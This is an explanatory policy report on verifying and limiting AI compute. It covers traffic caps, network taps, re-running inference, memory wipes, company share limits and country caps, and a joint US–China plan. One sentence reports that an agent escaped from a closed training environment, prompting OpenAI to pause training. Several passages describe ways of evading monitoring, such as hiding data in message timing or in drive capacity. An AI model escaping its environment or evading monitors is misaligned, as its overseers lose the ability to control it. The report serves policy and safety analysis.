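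Other training methods exchange much less data, but Lucid Computing estimates that the restrictions would still make them take at least 350 times as long. At roughly that rate, 720,000 chips would need about four years for a training run of 10^27 operations.

This estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and Lucid Computing has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap ten times higher would reduce it from a factor of 350 to 35. The slowdown also depends on auditors controlling which pods share a router, and could fall to a factor of about 25 if the company controlled this instead.

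The restrictions are much weaker for smaller models. In July 2026, an assessment of open problems in the AI Futures Project's verification plans considered a model with a trillion weights and a bandwidth cap of 10 megabytes per second per rack. Sending all the gradients would take more than a day. But a model of that size fits in one rack during training, so racks do not need to exchange data constantly. If they sent compressed updates only occasionally, training might be just ten times slower. It is unclear whether such methods work at the frontier, since the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

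The assessment's target was a slowdown of about a thousandfold, on the grounds that around 0.1% of the world's AI chips might escape monitoring even under optimistic assumptions. Beyond a thousandfold, a company would train faster on the hidden chips than on the monitored ones, so further restrictions would add little.

Lucid Computing's design does not cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning within a pod, or the training of any model that fits in one. It also complicates ordinary inference, because a model that searches the web or runs code would have to use machines outside the pod. The most extreme form of inference-only equipment is a chip with one model's weights built into the metal. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this as theoretically possible but too restrictive for an industry that replaces its models so often.

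### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a hashed, time-stamped record of traffic. Taps could collect this record while the company keeps the messages themselves.

Network taps are cheapest where the cables leave the building. The MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps there would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. They would record users' requests, the models' answers and the instructions from the company's engineers. Taps inside the building could also record gradients and the loading of models and training data. Traffic there is so heavy that auditors would probably have to sample it, at a cost of about 0.2% to 1.5% of the price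 of the data center, or $20 million to $150 million for the same site.

Much of the technology for network taps already exists. Stock exchanges use similar devices to record trades, and a simple splitter can copy the light in an optical fibre. Copper cables, which connect chips over short distances within a rack, are harder to tap. Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before suitable devices could be manufactured. A tap between racks would miss training that took place entirely within one rack. A company might also hide information in the timing or technical labels of its messages, so some taps would have to change these before passing the messages on.

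### Reproducing a model's output

Hashes of the traffic show that a company has not changed its records, but auditors still have to find out what the chips did. One approach relies on answers being easy to reproduce. If a company files a hash of a finished model and the software that runs it, anyone with that model can reproduce any of its answers from the text of the request with a small amount of computing. Even a million-token request takes up only about two megabytes.

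A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input as an ordinary request, and the final model depends on all of it. The company could divide the run into steps as small as an ordinary request, but each step starts from weights that the previous steps have changed, and the declared model does not contain those changes. For anyone to reproduce one step, the company would also have to supply the current state of the training, perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes for a large model, which is at least five million times the size of the request.

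*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* develops this idea into a test that would not reveal confidential information. Inference is "compartmentalized" because it consists of many small, separate computations. The paper argues that frontier training cannot have this property, even with algorithms designed to pass the test. If that is right, auditors could tell whether a company was training a large model without reading its code. The July assessment described the proposal as promising but did not establish whether it would work.

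As in compute accounting, auditors would need to re-run only a small random sample of the computations. If each computation were limited in size, a company could hide little work before auditors caught it.

Re-running inference is a stricter test if the results must match exactly, because a company could hide information in any differences that auditors tolerate. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on which requests a chip processes together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced outputs exactly by using a record of these conditions, without slowing down the original inference. Software could also imitate one Nvidia chip on another. The method works only if the inference software avoids certain operations whose order varies from run to run. Within that limit, it removes one of the main technical objections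 to re-running inference.

A company could keep its model secret by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In small experiments for the July assessment, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. The assessor argued that this would be manageable if the company had to prove only one token in a billion. One of the plan's designers replied that, according to experts, a proof might have to cover all the earlier text in a conversation, which could require another 10,000 times as much computation. The assessor doubted that this was necessary, and they did not settle the question.

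### Wiping memory

Bandwidth limits would work better if auditors could stop a rack from gradually building up a new model in its memory. They could require the company to wipe each rack regularly and reload only declared models. To prove that it had wiped a rack, the company would fill the memory with numbers calculated from a code that the auditors supplied. The auditors would then ask for the numbers at random positions, with a time limit too short to recalculate them. A machine that had kept other data would not have room for all the numbers.

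The engineering firm Amodo Design tested parts of this process on Nvidia H200 hardware. In *Memory Wipes*, it estimated that wiping one Nvidia GB200 system would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without the drives. The firm did not wipe a whole rack to get the 24-hour estimate. It filled one older 1-terabyte drive, which took about an hour and 35 minutes, and scaled that time up to 15 terabytes of storage.

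The July assessment took Amodo Design's figures to mean that more than 100 terabytes would remain unwiped across a full rack. Most of this would be spare capacity inside the drives, which a computer normally cannot reach but a determined owner might. Amodo Design expected to reduce the memory it could not wipe to less than a gigabyte. The larger figure is the safer assumption for auditors who suspect a company has modified its drives.

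The plan's designer replied that the racks should not contain drives. The company could keep approved models on storage elsewhere in the building and load them after each wipe, which would solve the problem of hidden capacity and cut the time to about 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would take up 3% of a rack's working time. The designer also suggested that auditors' own servers could fill the racks with random data over the fast internal network, and guessed that this would take minutes. Neither suggestion has been tested at full scale.

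### What auditors could use now

Auditors could start with power meters, traffic limits and taps at the edge of buildings reserved for inference, because the basic hardware is already on sale. With these tools they could probably detect a large, ordinary training run if the company made little effort to hide it. They could also make it very slow to train a model much larger than the ones the building serves. They could not yet rule out training of smaller models, or measure the share of computing a company uses for research to within a few percentage points.

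*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* judges that current prototypes leave enough slack for developers to work around them. Stronger measures, such as accounting for more than 95% of all computation and wiping memory every few minutes, could probably delay progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early. Wiping memory that often is currently impossible because each wipe takes 43 minutes.

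In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that checking only the split between training and inference would not be enough to prevent covert AI development. He wants evidence that identifies every computation. But his design assumes a hostile government with the world's best hackers, so a regulator checking a domestic company could accept weaker technical evidence.

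The most useful next experiment would be to measure the power use of many chips training together in a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues are planning such a study but do not yet have the equipment. Lucid Computing is preparing a prototype of its traffic limits, and Cankaya recommends testing taps in a data center used only for inference. The Institute for Progress wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would provide shared test equipment and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. Researchers could then test whether training can be hidden from all these methods at once, which an experiment on a single chip cannot show.

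## What do company limits add to country-level caps?

Company limits can restrict who uses AI chips and for what, which a country cap does not. But a limit on shares of a company's computing capacity doesn't restrict the total amount of compute, as a country cap can. A regulator that wants to control how much computing goes to a particular use therefore needs some version of both, although badly matched rules can make each other ineffective.

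### Share times total

Suppose auditors could measure exactly what share of its compute Birch uses for AI R&D. To know how much research Birch can do, they would still need its total:

*R* = *s* × *T*,

where *R* is research compute, *s* is the share and *T* is the company's total compute.

Suppose a company called Birch has one million H100-equivalents and uses 60% of them for AI R&D. If a new law limits the share to 10%, Birch's research compute falls sixfold, from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 100,000. But if its total compute then grows by a factor of *g* every year, its research compute returns to 600,000 after ln 6 ÷ ln *g* years, or about 1.6 years if the total triples each year.

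Tripling is only an illustration. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (AI Futures Project, 2025) predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A fleet growing at that rate would cancel the sixfold cut in 2.2 years. A leading developer's fleet may well grow faster than the world's stock. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and a fleet growing that fast would cancel the cut in about 15 months. Neither figure measures how fast any company's fleet is growing now, so two years is a rough estimate.

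Lawmakers could hold Birch's research at 100,000 chips by lowering the percentage limit every year. With 2.25-fold annual growth, the limit would have to fall from 10% to 4.4% after one year, 2.0% after two and 0.9% after three. By then, an audit error of one percentage point would be larger than the limit.

A ceiling on Birch's whole fleet, or on the number of chips that factories may produce, would have the same effect without changing the share. A country cap like the Diffusion Rule's would not, because it covers only chips abroad and Birch can keep adding chips in Texas.

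A share limit also leaves the other chips in place, so the company could return them to research. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder". After growing 2.25-fold a year for two years, Birch would own about five million H100-equivalents. If the law then lapsed, Birch could go back to using 60% of them for research within hours. That would be three million chips, five times as many as it used for research before the law.

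Outsiders who want to follow these limits need to know both a company's total compute and the share used for research, because the share alone does not reveal how much research the company can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Epoch AI's *AI chips* has an open database of chip sales, estimated from financial reports and company disclosures, which is more useful for estimating the world's total compute than any one developer's.

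### What a country cap leaves open

Suppose the United States caps Malaysia at 100,000 H100-equivalents. Officials can learn from the cap how much computing capacity Malaysia can hold at most, but not who owns the chips, who uses them or for what. A laboratory in Shanghai could rent 20,000 chips in each of five countries, for a total of 100,000, without any country exceeding its cap or any chip entering China.

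Each kind of company limit closes one of these gaps and leaves another open.

| Gap in a country cap | Limit that closes it | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One company fills the caps of many countries in turn | Location limit | Who rents the chips |
| A foreign laboratory rents chips in several capped countries | Customer limit | What permitted customers compute |
| The chips train new models instead of serving customers | Purpose limit, as a share | How fast the total grows |

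A country-level cap and a purpose limit on companies work best together when they cover the same chips. If Malaysia's cap is *C* chips and companies may use at most a share *s* of their chips there for AI R&D, research compute in Malaysia can't exceed *s* × *C*. With a cap of 100,000 and a share of 10%, that is 10,000 chips, whoever owns them. Research compute could exceed that if only the cap applied, because companies could use all 100,000 chips to train models, or if only the purpose limit applied, because each new company could add 10% of its own chips.

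This ceiling fails if lawmakers calculate the share from all the chips a company has worldwide. Birch, with a million chips and a 10% allowance, could use 100,000 for research and put all of them in Malaysia. If officials fear that someone in Malaysia will steal a new model, they need to base the share on the company's chips there. A worldwide share is what they need if they want to slow AI development everywhere, since research in Malaysia advances the technology as much as research in Texas.

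Country-level caps could also close a gap in limits that apply site by site. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers applies separately to each data center or linked group, so the total capacity a country can supply to them rises with the number of unconnected sites. A second threshold for the whole country would limit that total, though BIS would have to add up the capacity that every operator there supplies to Chinese customers.

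### Where the limits conflict

The Diffusion Rule exempted approved companies from the country cap, so the cap did not limit the total number of chips in a country. The 7% limit on what a large provider could place in one country did not restrict the total either, because it applied to each provider separately. Five providers with a million chips each could together have installed 350,000 in a country capped at 50,000.

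BIS deliberately gave up control of the total. Rhodium Group described the rule as a source of leverage, since BIS restricted shipments worldwide and then relaxed the restrictions for data center providers that agreed to track and regularly report where their chips were. The exemption from country caps was part of what those companies got in return.

A rule could preserve some of both by setting two caps, say 50,000 H100-equivalents for unapproved companies and 500,000 for everyone together. Approved companies would still have much more room, and the total would be limited. But the first large provider to arrive could use up most of the second cap.

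Location and purpose limits can also conflict. Under the requirement to keep 75% of its compute in allied countries, a provider at the limit had to add 40,000 chips overall to place another 10,000 elsewhere. If it had also been limited to using 10% of its compute for AI R&D, a rule meant to slow research, those 40,000 chips would have let it use 4,000 more for R&D.

A purpose limit that moves compute from research to customers also makes existing models cheaper and easier to get, including for foreign rivals who want to distil them (train their own model on a stronger model's answers). IFP wants federal agencies to help companies counter distillation. That help would matter more under a minimum share for external inference, because companies would have a legal reason to look for customers and less reason to turn doubtful ones away.

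### The risk that China catches up

American purpose limits would not bind Chinese developers, who could keep working at full speed. The AI Futures Project considered this objection when it proposed its minimum shares in August. It put the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasoned that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

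If China is six months behind and would need twelve months to close the gap, it would be moving at half its present pace once it had nothing new to copy. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project made the estimate, concluded in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI. He suggested that companies use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for R&D, where he thought perhaps half was going. He guessed, off the top of his head, that this would slow progress by 25% or 50% and let China catch up only a little. With a 50% slowdown, the numbers above imply that the gap would hardly close at all.

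These numbers are one group's judgement, and nobody has tested them. Chinese developers might put more effort into original research if there were less to copy. They would also keep whatever they had already taken.

The group's other replies do not depend on the exact size of the American lead. American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. Their security cannot yet keep out a determined government, so in a race China might steal each new capability soon after an American company reached it. Slowing down while rapidly improving security could therefore lengthen the lead. China might also copy the regulation. The security point seems the strongest of these for sceptics of a slowdown, since it holds even for someone who cares only about staying ahead.

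Country-level controls affect how long the American lead over China would last under a domestic limit. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to give the United States more time to manage automated AI research. If such controls cut China's independent pace from half of today's to a third, a six-month lead would last 18 months instead of 12 during an American halt.

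That time can run out before the most dangerous period begins. Everyone at the AI Futures Project favours aggressive limits from around when AI fully automates coding, but they disagree about whether to start today. Their median forecasts for full automation of coding fall between 2027 and 2030.

### Joint limits in the AI 2040 plan

An agreement with China could last longer than a domestic limit. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed design for one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, written as a scenario of what the group recommends rather than what it predicts. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who also wrote some of the plan.

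The United States and China would begin with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Next they would look for existing chips. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments would trace many of the other chips through sales records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of all chips.

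Both countries would then move the chips to licensed data centers that the other could inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for these centers to take one or two years to prepare. The initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, according to 80,000 Hours, and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Each government would still regulate its own companies but could see what the other country's companies were doing.

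Inside these data centers, companies could train and sell models up to a shared ceiling on capability. The two countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and go on to superintelligence only around 2040. The plan counts each country's chips and limits what any company may build. It doesn't need a limit on the share of compute used for research, and total compute keeps growing.

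A commenter from Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, prefers to restrict that growth. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, they proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute, which would slow algorithmic progress without forbidding it. They thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Their proposal is the closest to a true cap on *T*.

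### The chips nobody finds

The 98.5% figure is an estimate of what two cooperating governments could do, and public information falls far short of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used public data to cover more than 500 systems, which it estimates hold 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Sales records would fill much of the gap, but they are least reliable for smuggled chips, because smugglers put false customers in the records. Erich Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, which suggests the problem could be large, though the rented chips are mostly in commercial data centers that inspectors could find.

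Suppose China has 10 million H100-equivalents and hides 1.5% of them, or 150,000. At peak 16-bit speed, the hidden chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight days. The plan therefore relies on the hidden chips being few compared with the monitored ones, but a strict purpose limit would reduce how many monitored chips China could use for AI R&D. If it could use 20% of them, its open projects would have nearly two million chips, 13 times as many as the hidden project. At 5%, they would have about 490,000, a little over three times as many. At 1%, they would have fewer than the hidden project. A tighter limit on declared research thus requires a more complete search for hidden chips.

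The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo also argues, independently of that estimate, that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's companies, with far more compute, to get there in a few months if nothing restrains them. Fear of hidden chips should therefore make people want a deal more. This is a good answer to people who would prefer an open race, but it is less useful to a government deciding how long to stay in the deal, because the monitored companies would be held at the ceiling while the hidden project caught up.

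IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without another country's cooperation. Such methods would help because inspectors can only visit sites they know about.

### Objections to a joint limit

Governments leave agreements, as Alexander shows with two examples. Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed, the situation would be worse than when it began, because compute would have built up in the meantime. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

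The plan therefore makes new data centers easy to destroy. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. This location limit would have the opposite aim to the Diffusion Rule's, which kept most of a provider's compute in allied countries partly to prevent its seizure.

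Each government would then be able to cripple part of the other's economy, perhaps in disputes that aren't about AI as well. Kokotajlo wants the step to be too costly to use in a dispute over tariffs. But the cost rises as the economy depends more on AI, so the threat may be least believable in the later years, when the models are most dangerous. He describes the stage before governments take that step as "yelling at each other and bargaining", so diplomats would have a lot to work out before either side would sign.

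China may not want to sign an agreement anyway. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably believe that time is on their side, and that they will want a deal only if they start to fear losing control of AI or realise that they are not catching up. He also thinks American export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. If chips reach China through smugglers, even the Chinese government may not know where they are, so it can't prove that it is complying. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Weakly enforced country caps are therefore a problem for a later agreement as well as for BIS.

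Inspectors would still need some trust after finding the chips. METR's team had unusually broad access when it assessed AI research at Anthropic in October, yet much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Chinese inspectors at an American company would face the same ambiguity, with less goodwill on both sides. Kokotajlo worries that a visiting inspector could mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research, or that a company could do what it liked between visits. To address this, the plan calls for publishing nearly everything that happens in research data centers, so that rivals and outside scientists can look for violations too, while keeping data centers that serve customers private.

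Publishing research also creates a risk. A commenter on the announcement argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to need only modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centers largely ineffective. The commenter wanted to restrict the spread of research instead. Another commenter replied that if American and Chinese officials shared such a secret, each government could use the algorithm without the other knowing. Chip counts and company limits would offer little protection in that case.

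### Who gains from a share limit

Limiting the share of compute that companies may use for AI R&D could also protect the largest companies from competition. If the limit is 10%, Birch can use 100,000 chips for research, while a newcomer with 20,000 chips can use 2,000. The limit also hurts the newcomer more because it needs to develop a model before it has any customers to serve. A cap on total compute would make it even harder for the newcomer to compete, since it could expand only by buying or renting chips from companies that already had them.

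Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California's SB 27 does with its spending threshold, but a company that grows past the threshold becomes subject to the limit just as it becomes a serious competitor. By contrast, a shared ceiling on capability makes the leading companies stop there while others catch up. The AI Futures Project regards this as a benefit because it doesn't want a few firms to control the most capable systems. Licensing chip buyers could still favour established firms, depending on how the two governments ran the licensing.

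### Limits on capability

A fixed amount of research compute becomes more productive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If Birch's total stayed constant, that rate would offset the sixfold cut in 1.6 years. If its fleet also grew 2.25-fold a year, the two would offset it in about 11 months. Both calculations are somewhat pessimistic, because less research compute should also mean fewer new algorithms. But they explain why a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

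A model's loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct next token, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower on both. Companies would have to use the same text and units to compare their scores.

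In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested basing the first limit on whether people could still monitor what models do.

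Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, an organisation to check compliance or a penalty for breaking it. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) was sarcastic about a warning from someone in a position to slow down. OpenAI answers that cautious companies need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. It reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had weakened its competitive position.

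Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, so a company at the limit could keep the same base model and put all its effort into that stage.

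A purpose limit would count that reinforcement learning as AI R&D, so it covers the stage that a limit on loss misses. A limit on loss accounts for improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of chips does not. Loss also has a practical advantage, because a company can monitor it during a training run and stop before it reaches the limit. To confirm that the run had stopped, an outside auditor would still need to know which chips the company owned and what they were running.
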